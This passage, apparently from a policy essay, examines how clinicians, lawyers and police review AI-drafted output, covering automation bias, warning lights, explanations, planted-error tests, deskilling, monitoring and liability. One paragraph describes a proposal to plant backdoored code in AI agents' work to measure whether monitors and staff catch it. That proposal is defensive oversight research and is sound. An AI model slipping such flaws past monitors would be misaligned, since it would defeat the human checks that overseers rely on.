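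There is a little evidence that documentation affects which AI models developers download. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, researchers added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had lacked them, and downloads then tended to rise. More downloads don't mean that developers chose better, since a detailed card may simply make a model look more professional.

Hospitals may not be well organised to use the information, either. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including clinicians, managers, IT staff and vendors. Even people involved in buying AI tools often found the process opaque and hard to reconstruct, and staff in the same hospital sometimes disagreed about how it worked. To save clinicians' time, hospitals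 left them out of the early stages, then found that some products did not meet everyday needs. One radiologist said that "very basic things" were often missing.

The interviews took place in late 2023 and early 2024, and the main analysis used only the 16 conducted by the German team, so they can't show how common these problems are now. But they cast doubt on the idea that documents are useful as long as they reach the buyer. If validation results go to the purchasing department but never reach the radiologists who could interpret them, the hospital is hardly better informed for having them.

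Auditors can also learn things that no vendor's description would contain. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to screen requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of records that the EFF obtained through a lawsuit. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. Such a system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, so this isn't an error rate. But an official who saw that reviewers were approving more than half of those requests would know to look into why, while a clinician reviewing them one at a time might never learn the total.

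## Whether design, training and practice can keep users able to check

Users rarely have time to read up on a feature, but its designers can put a warning or an explanation next to each output. Employers can train their staff, test whether they catch planted mistakes, or have them do some of their work without AI.

### Warning lights

A reviewer with little time needs to know where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These findings are participants' impressions, not measures of how many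 errors they caught, but they suggest that reviewers would welcome some guidance.

Qazi and colleagues tested one kind of guidance in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case. The group with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group on a test of diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

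Three AI models set the light's colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation. According to Qazi and colleagues, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

In the group's earlier trial, wrong advice in three of six cases lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 points might undo about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval for the gain is also wide, running from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it. Doctors in the warning group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

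The light may work less well on the model's own errors than on errors planted by researchers. GPT-5.1, which gave the advice, was also one of the three models that set the light's colour. It can probably recognise a planted mistake, but it is likely to be confident in its own. The other two models may share some of its mistakes, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

The result also doesn't show what physicians did when the light was wrong, which could determine whether the light helps overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users catch a third of a feature's errors without a light. With the light, they catch 60% of the errors it marks red, but only 10% of the others because they have relaxed. If the light marks 80% of the errors, users catch half of them overall. If it marks only 30%, they catch a quarter, which is worse than having no light. Under these assumptions,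 the light must mark almost half of the errors before users catch more than they would without it.

False alarms take up time and may lead users to change correct outputs. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the light marks 80 of those and 90 of the correct ones, spending an extra minute on each marked draft would take almost three hours, compared with almost 17 hours for every draft. A fairly accurate light could therefore make careful reading practical, but the hospital would first have to test the light on the feature's real errors.

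Telling users the AI's overall accuracy may encourage them to check its output if the figure is modest, but a high figure may discourage checking, as perhaps happened in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment.

### Explanations

Early results cast doubt on the idea that users might notice where an AI went wrong if it showed how it reached its conclusion. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a more recent review of medical education, likewise concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

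The format of the explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format.

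| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 63 words |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 209 words |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 189 words |

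Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They did better overall partly because GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage.

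When shown a list, the radiologists usually gave the first diagnosis on it even when it was wrong, although the right one appeared lower down in three of the seven such cases. This is the more surprising result because a list seems to invite comparison, which is one reason to worry about the FDA's decision to allow software that names only one option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities.

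Each format had only four to seven wrong cases, and these were not all the same across formats. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without GPT-4. Still, the difference between the list and the other formats is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that more options mean more scrutiny.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so their review failed one of Schlicker and colleagues' two tests of successful oversight. The step-by-step group passed the other test because it was more accurate than the radiologists who had no AI.

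The reasoning added about 126 words to the plain diagnosis, or roughly half a minute of reading. That is a lot for a doctor who spends two and a half minutes on a message. A shorter explanation that is easy to check might be more useful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

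In a drafted reply, the equivalent might be a link from each dose to its source in the medication list. The doctor could check the dose in two seconds. But the links would not help her notice that the draft had ignored the patient's chest pain, because there would be no sentence about it to link from.

### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to address this problem by having users form their own view. The idea came from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed in 2003 that doctors learn routines, such as asking what else could explain the symptoms, to interrupt mental shortcuts.

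*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar interruptions built into software. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose substitutes for ingredients high in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought.

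Later results have been less favourable. Cognitive forcing did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

If forcing makes users resist all advice, its value depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a feature is wrong 10% of the time, and forcing raises the catch rate from 33% to 50%. In 1,000 drafts, users correct 17 more errors. But if forcing also makes them spoil 4% of correct drafts instead of 2%, they introduce 18 new errors. Forcing would be clearly worthwhile for a feature that is wrong 30% of the time, and harmful for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

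Forcing also can't give users knowledge they lack. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at bias has helped only sometimes. Limited skill with heart sounds may be why forcing didn't help Schlicker's participants.

Forming a hypothesis before seeing a suggestion may make physicians harder to mislead, but it may also keep them from benefiting from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

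For drafted text, full cognitive forcing would mean writing the reply before seeing the draft, which defeats the purpose of the feature. A lighter version might ask the doctor to note in a few words what the reply must cover. Typing "Refill, chest pain" takes five seconds and would make it easier to see that the draft dealt only with the refill. It would take a trial to show whether this works, and doctors might soon type anything to get past the box. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at strategic points instead of everywhere, which would at least limit the annoyance.

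### Training

Training courses are popular with employers, but a doctor who feels more confident after a course isn't necessarily better at finding mistakes. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning some staff to the course and comparing how many errors each group catches. Qazi and colleagues' trials can't provide this, because neither had an untrained group.

An older experiment suggests that how users are trained matters. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though not always thoroughly enough. This supports the European Data Protection Supervisor's recommendation to show reviewers examples of a system's failures. A general lecture on hallucinations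 may not have the same effect as being misled by an error in the software one uses every day.

Medical training may protect doctors more than training about AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast imaging cases with an AI's risk estimates. The more advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of showing automation bias that the others had. If junior residents showed it half the time, senior ones would show it about 8% of the time. Because the study had only 20 residents, the true difference could be much smaller. An employer can't reproduce years of specialist training in a course, but it can consider seniority in the relevant field when deciding who reviews what.

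A 20-hour course like the one in Qazi's first trial would take Groningen's hundred doctors 2,000 hours in total, or about a year of one doctor's working time. Some of the lessons would go out of date when the vendor changed the model.

### Planted errors

Airports have long had a way to train and measure people who look for rare problems. While security officers screen luggage, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer reports the threat, the software identifies it as fictitious and she checks the bag again without it. If she misses it, the software alerts her to the miss and records it.

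One purpose is to make threats less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Users of a reliable AI feature may likewise miss its rare errors.

At least one professional product can plant errors in AI output. Police departments that use Draft One, the report-writing software, can switch on a setting that adds absurd sentences to each draft. In one example from Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". Officers can't submit the report or copy its text until they have removed these sentences. Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, notes that the setting doesn't cover every department.

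This shows that errors can be planted in real work, but it is a weak test. An officer can pass it by skimming for mentions of squirrels, without noticing that the draft has the wrong person making a threat. It also doesn't produce a catch rate, because the audit entries that Axon describes record when an officer requested a draft and signed a statement that he had reviewed it, but not how many planted sentences he overlooked at first.

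Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of a draft's words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement by rearranging sentences without correcting any false statements. If the draft is already accurate, the officer must still change it. EFF reports that a bug let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

A better test would use plausible errors that matter, such as a wrong dose, "left" instead of "right", or a missing symptom. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents do research and write code. Each company would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the staff. This would measure the monitors and staff together, so a company would have to record the flaws its programmers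 caught separately to learn how well they review code.

Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors and its doctors catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The hospital can tell that its doctors miss many errors, but not whether they miss a quarter or half.

To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the hospital would need about 370 planted errors, or fewer than four per doctor if it has a hundred doctors. Measuring one doctor is much harder. If she reviews 25 drafts a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, she will take about five months to see 50 of them. The hospital can therefore learn a lot about its doctors as a group before it can fairly rank any of them.

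It would also need separate figures for different kinds of error. If the children's emergency department had planted only unsupported statements, which its clinicians were good at catching, it would have greatly overestimated how well they reviewed.

Planted errors would take little time. If the doctor needs half a minute to correct one and meets one in every 50 drafts, they add less than a second per draft on average. Safety is a bigger concern, because a planted dose, unlike a fictitious gun, becomes a real error if it reaches a patient. The software would have to hold the message and remove the dose before sending it, which is easy if the doctor has left the sentence alone but harder if she has rewritten it and kept the wrong number.

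Planted errors may also change how people review. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who see more targets become more willing to report one, so they miss fewer but raise more false alarms. Doctors might similarly start to "correct" drafts that were right. And if the feature makes an error in only one draft in 500, while one in 50 contains a planted error, about ten out of eleven errors a doctor sees will be planted. She might start to treat the checking as a game, or resent it.

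### Keeping the skill to work without AI

These remedies all assume that the user could do the work herself. Bainbridge warned that people lose this ability when a machine does the work for them, and a 2025 study of colonoscopies seemed to show such a loss.

Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They measured how often the doctors, working without the AI, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this rate fell from 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

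This was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. In that period, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of the colonoscopies they did with the AI, which is also lower than their rate before it arrived, so loss of skill looks less likely to be the whole explanation. Three months is also a short time for experts to forget how to recognise a growth.

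The doctors may have changed their habits instead. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search less actively when it is off.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed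 significantly from its starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explains the difference, the suggestion is less reassuring for embedded features, because people normally keep using them, as the Polish doctors did.

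The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which lasted about two years for some of them, and this could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

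Neither study measured how many of the AI's mistakes doctors caught. But a doctor who finds fewer growths by herself will probably find fewer of the ones the AI fails to mark. The implications for written work are less clear. A doctor who has approved drafts for five years may still know the right dose but be slower to think of a question that the draft should have included.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate people through oversight work and give them regular practice without AI. They base these proposals on research on automation but do not test them. For drafted replies, such practice might take little extra time. The Groningen doctors took about as long to answer a message with a draft as without one, so switching off the drafts one day a week would hardly have slowed them down. Where a feature saves a lot of time, the same policy would give up a fifth of the saving. The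 hospital could also compare the replies from those days with the rest to find out whether its doctors make fewer mistakes with the feature or without it.

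## Whether employers and vendors can check what users cannot

Better warnings and training can help a user find mistakes in the output on her screen. They help much less with faults that show up only across hundreds of outputs, so the layered model described earlier adds people who review many cases together. These reviewers need the right data, and their employers need a reason to pay for the work.

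### Faults that show only in the totals

Suppose the error rate of a drafting feature rises from 2% to 4%. A user who sees 20 drafts a week will get 0.4 more errors a week on average, while an organisation whose staff see 10,000 drafts a week will get 200 more. The user will have no errors in 44% of weeks, compared with 67% before. If she notices only a third of the errors, she will find one about every four weeks instead of every seven or eight. She is unlikely to conclude that the software has got worse.

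Her employer could detect the change. If its 500 users each notice a third of the errors and report them, the number of weekly reports will rise from about 67 to about 133, far more than chance would explain. Even if they report only a tenth of the errors they notice, the change should be clear within a month.

A bad software update can double the error rate overnight. A slow decline is harder to see, even in the totals. It can happen, for example, when doctors start prescribing drugs that the model's training data barely covered. If the same rise took 40 weeks, each week would bring only about five more errors than the one before. To notice it, someone would have to compare the current figures with those from when the feature was new.

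Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose the error rate is 2% overall but 10% for patients who speak through an interpreter, and these patients account for 5% of drafts. Out of 10,000 drafts, 500 would concern these patients, and 50 of those would be wrong. A doctor who sees one such patient a week would encounter an error in this group about once every ten weeks. The hospital's overall error rate would also look normal unless someone separated the figures by group.

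Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that an algorithm used in the United States to choose patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites this among the documented failures of hospital AI. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have discovered the bias, which appeared only when researchers compared many patients with similar scores.

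A hospital also can't always rely on results from other hospitals. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. In most Maryland hospitals, two of the models wrongly flagged Black patients more often and missed white patients more often. The size of the gap varied between hospitals using the same model, and it varied more in Florida than in Maryland. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment.

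### What it takes to find them

User reports are easy to collect, but they include only the errors that users notice. To find the others, an organisation has to check a random sample of outputs against a reliable source, such as the recording of the visit for a visit note. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% after a change to the AI feature, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need to check about 1,100 drafts from before the change and 1,100 from after.

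The user with 20 drafts a week would need more than a year to see 1,100. The organisation produces that many in a day, but reading them would take more than 80 hours at the four and a half minutes per note that clinicians needed for editing in one simulation. Listening to the recordings would take longer. In a small organisation, five lawyers who each see 20 drafts a week would need 11 weeks to produce enough drafts for one sample.

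The organisation also needs to know which version of the software produced each draft. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 4% halfway through a month, the monthly average will be 3%, and without version records nobody will know which drafts came before the update and which came after. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat each update as a formal change that must pass tests first and can be reversed. This is hard when the vendor controls the timing. Heidi Health's *Heidi Terms of Use* (2026), the British terms for a widely used AI scribe, allow the company to change the product "in our sole discretion".

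Vendors often have much of the data. In Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, health lawyer Alaap Shah notes that developers often hold the logs and performance figures a hospital would need to explain a failure. A vendor also knows when it changed the software and can combine outputs from thousands of small customers.

At least one legal vendor, Thomson Reuters, has reserved the right to check its AI using customers' prompts and outputs. Its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) allow this "for evaluative purposes", to keep the AI "safe, ethical and effective". The company also promises to keep potentially sensitive material out of the samples, so it may learn less about the confidential work where mistakes matter most.

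How much a vendor can check alone depends on whether it has access to the relevant facts. Thomson Reuters can check a citation against the judgment because judgments are public. The vendor of a drafting feature can't tell from its logs that a doctor changed a patient's medication by phone yesterday, so it needs that information from the hospital. Schlicker and colleagues, in whose study physicians mostly failed to notice an AI's performance collapsing, suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions at scale, but they also want clinicians to contribute what they know.

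### How many hospitals test their AI

Experts broadly agree that organisations should monitor AI after they start using it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 governance frameworks and found that 16 called for this. In practice, organisations do less monitoring than experts recommend.

The best evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's annual national survey of hospitals, which asks whether they have tested their predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts, on their own patients' data. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the 2024 answers in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 65.6% had tested most or all of them for accuracy, 52.9% had tested most or all for bias, and 53.3% monitored most or all of them after launch.

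Fewer than half (46.7%) did all three, and about a third (32.6%) did none of the three for most of their models. Those hospitals may have tested a few models, but a hospital that tests two of its ten models learns little about the other eight.

Testing is becoming more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses the same surveys but a differently defined group of hospitals. In that group, the share testing most or all models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

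These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their AI. One person answered for each hospital, about half of all hospitals replied, and a "test" could be a thorough study or a brief look at a vendor's dashboard. A test before launch also can't reveal a decline in performance two years later.

Among hospitals that used predictive models, 78% had models from the vendor of their record system. An earlier study, based on 2023 data, found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used their record vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The source of the model may not be the cause, since hospitals that can build models have the staff to test them. But some buyers may also assume that a large vendor has already done the testing, though Michigan's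 experience with Epic's sepsis model is a good reason not to assume this.

Less is known about features that write text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of hospitals used AI to draft visit notes in 2025 and 42% used it to write messages to patients. Of the hospitals with AI-written messages, 77% relied solely on their record vendor for the tool. The 2024 questions on testing covered only predictive models, so they don't show how many hospitals check these drafts. One worrying sign is that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models were already using generative AI in their record system.

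Hospitals are setting up committees and procedures to govern AI. In a 2025 survey of health system finance chiefs, 70% reported some process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier, but only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. A committee may approve purchases without ever measuring a tool's error rate. American hospitals will have to do more of the checking themselves once the federal rules on model cards and monitoring end in late December.

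No comparable survey seems to exist for law firms, councils or software companies. Software companies should find checking easiest, since they already keep every version of their code and can often trace a fault to the change that caused it, but they would still have to record which changes the AI wrote. Among public agencies, Allegheny County at least kept records good enough for researchers to reconstruct the risk scores its hotline workers should have seen.

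### What NHS England asks for

England has more detailed instructions for one type of feature, AI scribes. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in January 2026, organisations that adopt them should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, train users and make sure that users approve every output before anyone acts on it. Organisations should also audit clinical notes regularly and review incident reports.

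Two of the recommendations address faults that users can't see. Organisations should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and compare users' reports with their own observations. They should also confirm that the product works for people with different accents, since it may do worse with people who have regional dialects or speech disorders, or who speak English as a second language.

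This is close to what the arithmetic requires, but it leaves each hospital to decide how many notes to check and how often. NHS England also doesn't give an error rate at which a hospital should stop using the product. A hospital that audits 1,000 notes against recordings and one that skims 20 could both say they had followed the guidance.

Hospitals also can't rely on NHS England to have tested the products. Suppliers on its list certify themselves, and their evidence receives only "preliminary completion checks", according to *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. That page, last edited in May 2026, says guidance on evaluation and monitoring will follow during 2026 and 2027, but NHS planning rules already direct organisations to deploy the technology "at pace". Many will therefore be using scribes before there is a national method for evaluating them.

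Privacy rules make checking harder. Hospitals should normally delete recordings and transcripts once they have a verified summary, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). The clinician usually verifies the summary, so once she approves it, the hospital may delete the only evidence that could show what she missed. The guidance does allow hospitals to keep recordings to monitor how well a tool performs. To limit the privacy risk, a hospital could keep a random sample for a few weeks and delete the rest.

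### Who pays when someone approved the mistake

Whether anyone does this work depends partly on who is held responsible for errors. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in most US states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation that reaches patient care, whatever the vendor's contract includes.

In England, professional responsibility and financial liability can fall on different parties. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff that they are "professionally responsible" for information that a scribe collects for them. But the hospital trust may have to meet a patient's claim for compensation, because it can't hand over its duty of care. NHS England's guidance for adopters says this can happen when nobody can identify another liable party, or when the supplier lacks enough insurance or doesn't accept full responsibility.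 The trust could then sue the supplier. Few court cases have tested any of this.

Lawyers are responsible to the court for what they file. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, where nobody checked the AI's citations, a retired judge ordered the two law firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise the individual lawyers. The firms could have set up a routine for checking citations. The order did not penalise the companies whose AI tools one of the lawyers had used.

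Vendors use their contracts to make customers responsible for checking. Heidi Health warns in its terms that its notes may be inaccurate or incomplete, and that "it is your responsibility to evaluate the accuracy of any Heidi Content". The company provides the software "as is" and limits its total liability in any year to that year's fees, so a doctor who pays £1,000 a year could recover at most £1,000. If she breaks the terms, for instance by using a note without reviewing it, she may also have to cover the company's losses from a patient's claim.

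The terms for clinicians from Abridge, an American maker of AI scribes, were last updated in December 2022. They disclaim any warranty of accuracy and limit the company's liability to $1,000. For a test version of a generative product, LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Generative AI Product Terms* (2025) state that the company's liability "is nil". Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids customers from using the company's AI to help give legal advice "unless reviewed by a licensed or qualified professional".

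The limits in the British and American terms apply only as far as the law allows, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. Large hospitals can negotiate their own contracts, but a doctor who signs up online is probably offered only the standard terms.

Abridge's terms bar users from publishing test results for the product, or comparisons with others, without the company's written consent. A clinic that found twice as many errors in notes about patients with strong accents would need Abridge's permission to warn other clinics. The company may fear careless or misleading comparisons, but the clause also makes it harder for small customers to detect problems by combining what they know.

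### The new European rules

The EU is about to make it easier for injured people to claim from vendors. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Some countries will probably be late. Only about a third had published draft laws in June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

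Suppose the software drafts a reply with the wrong dose, a doctor approves it, and the patient is injured. Under the directive, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient if a defect in the software also caused the injury. The vendor can't avoid this liability by contract, so a clause telling doctors to check every draft would not protect it from the patient's claim. The vendor also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce.

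But the patient still has to show that the software was defective, although the directive makes this easier by letting courts presume some facts and order companies to disclose evidence. A vendor could argue that a mistake alone doesn't make a draft meant for review defective, because nobody is entitled to expect such a draft to be perfect. Courts have not yet decided how far to accept this argument. If they do accept it, the review step could protect vendors from liability that their contracts can't exclude.

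The directive will help patients more than lawyers' clients. It covers harm to people but not lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on what the directive means for AI agents. A client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented case would normally have to claim against the lawyer, who might then recover little from the vendor under their contract.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims against organisations that use it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. Lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

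### Whether liability should stay with the user

The best argument for holding users liable, mentioned earlier, is that people may read more carefully when they have to answer for their decisions. Vendors can add that they never meet the patient and don't control what the doctor changes. If the vendor paid for every mistake, a busy doctor would have less reason to open the chart, and the vendor might add so many warnings that nobody would read them.

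But careful reading by users is an inefficient way to deal with a fault that affects many drafts, such as a prompt that makes the software leave out side effects. If 500 users each spent an extra minute on each of their 20 weekly drafts, they would use about 167 hours a week, twice the time needed to check one sample of 1,100 drafts. They would still miss some of the omissions and have to repeat the work the next week, whereas the vendor could correct the prompt once.

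If users bear the losses from such errors, the vendor saves little by preventing them, so the misplaced blame Elish criticizes also weakens the vendor's incentive to improve. Competition may still push vendors to improve, since a hospital can refuse to renew a contract. That pressure is weaker when the feature comes with a record system that would take years to replace, or when customers can't publish what they find.

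Putting the cost on the employer has advantages over both. A hospital can discipline a doctor who never reads her drafts, but it can also give her more time, check a sample of the drafts and switch the feature off. If it has to compensate patients, it has a reason to consider all of these. It will still need the vendor's help, which it should secure before signing the contract. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) suggests that hospitals ask for performance data, notice when accuracy falls, approval rights over major changes to the algorithm, and the right to audit.

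Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks hospitals are in a good position to bargain because so many vendors want to sell to them. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, she advises them to record which version of each tool they use, monitor the riskiest tools most closely and negotiate contracts that make developers carry a fair share of liability. A large hospital may be able to follow that advice. A family doctor who subscribes to an AI scribe online can't negotiate an audit clause, and has too few patients to detect a slow decline in its performance. For doctors like her, a regulator or a national health service would have to do the checking, or require the vendor to do it and publish the results.
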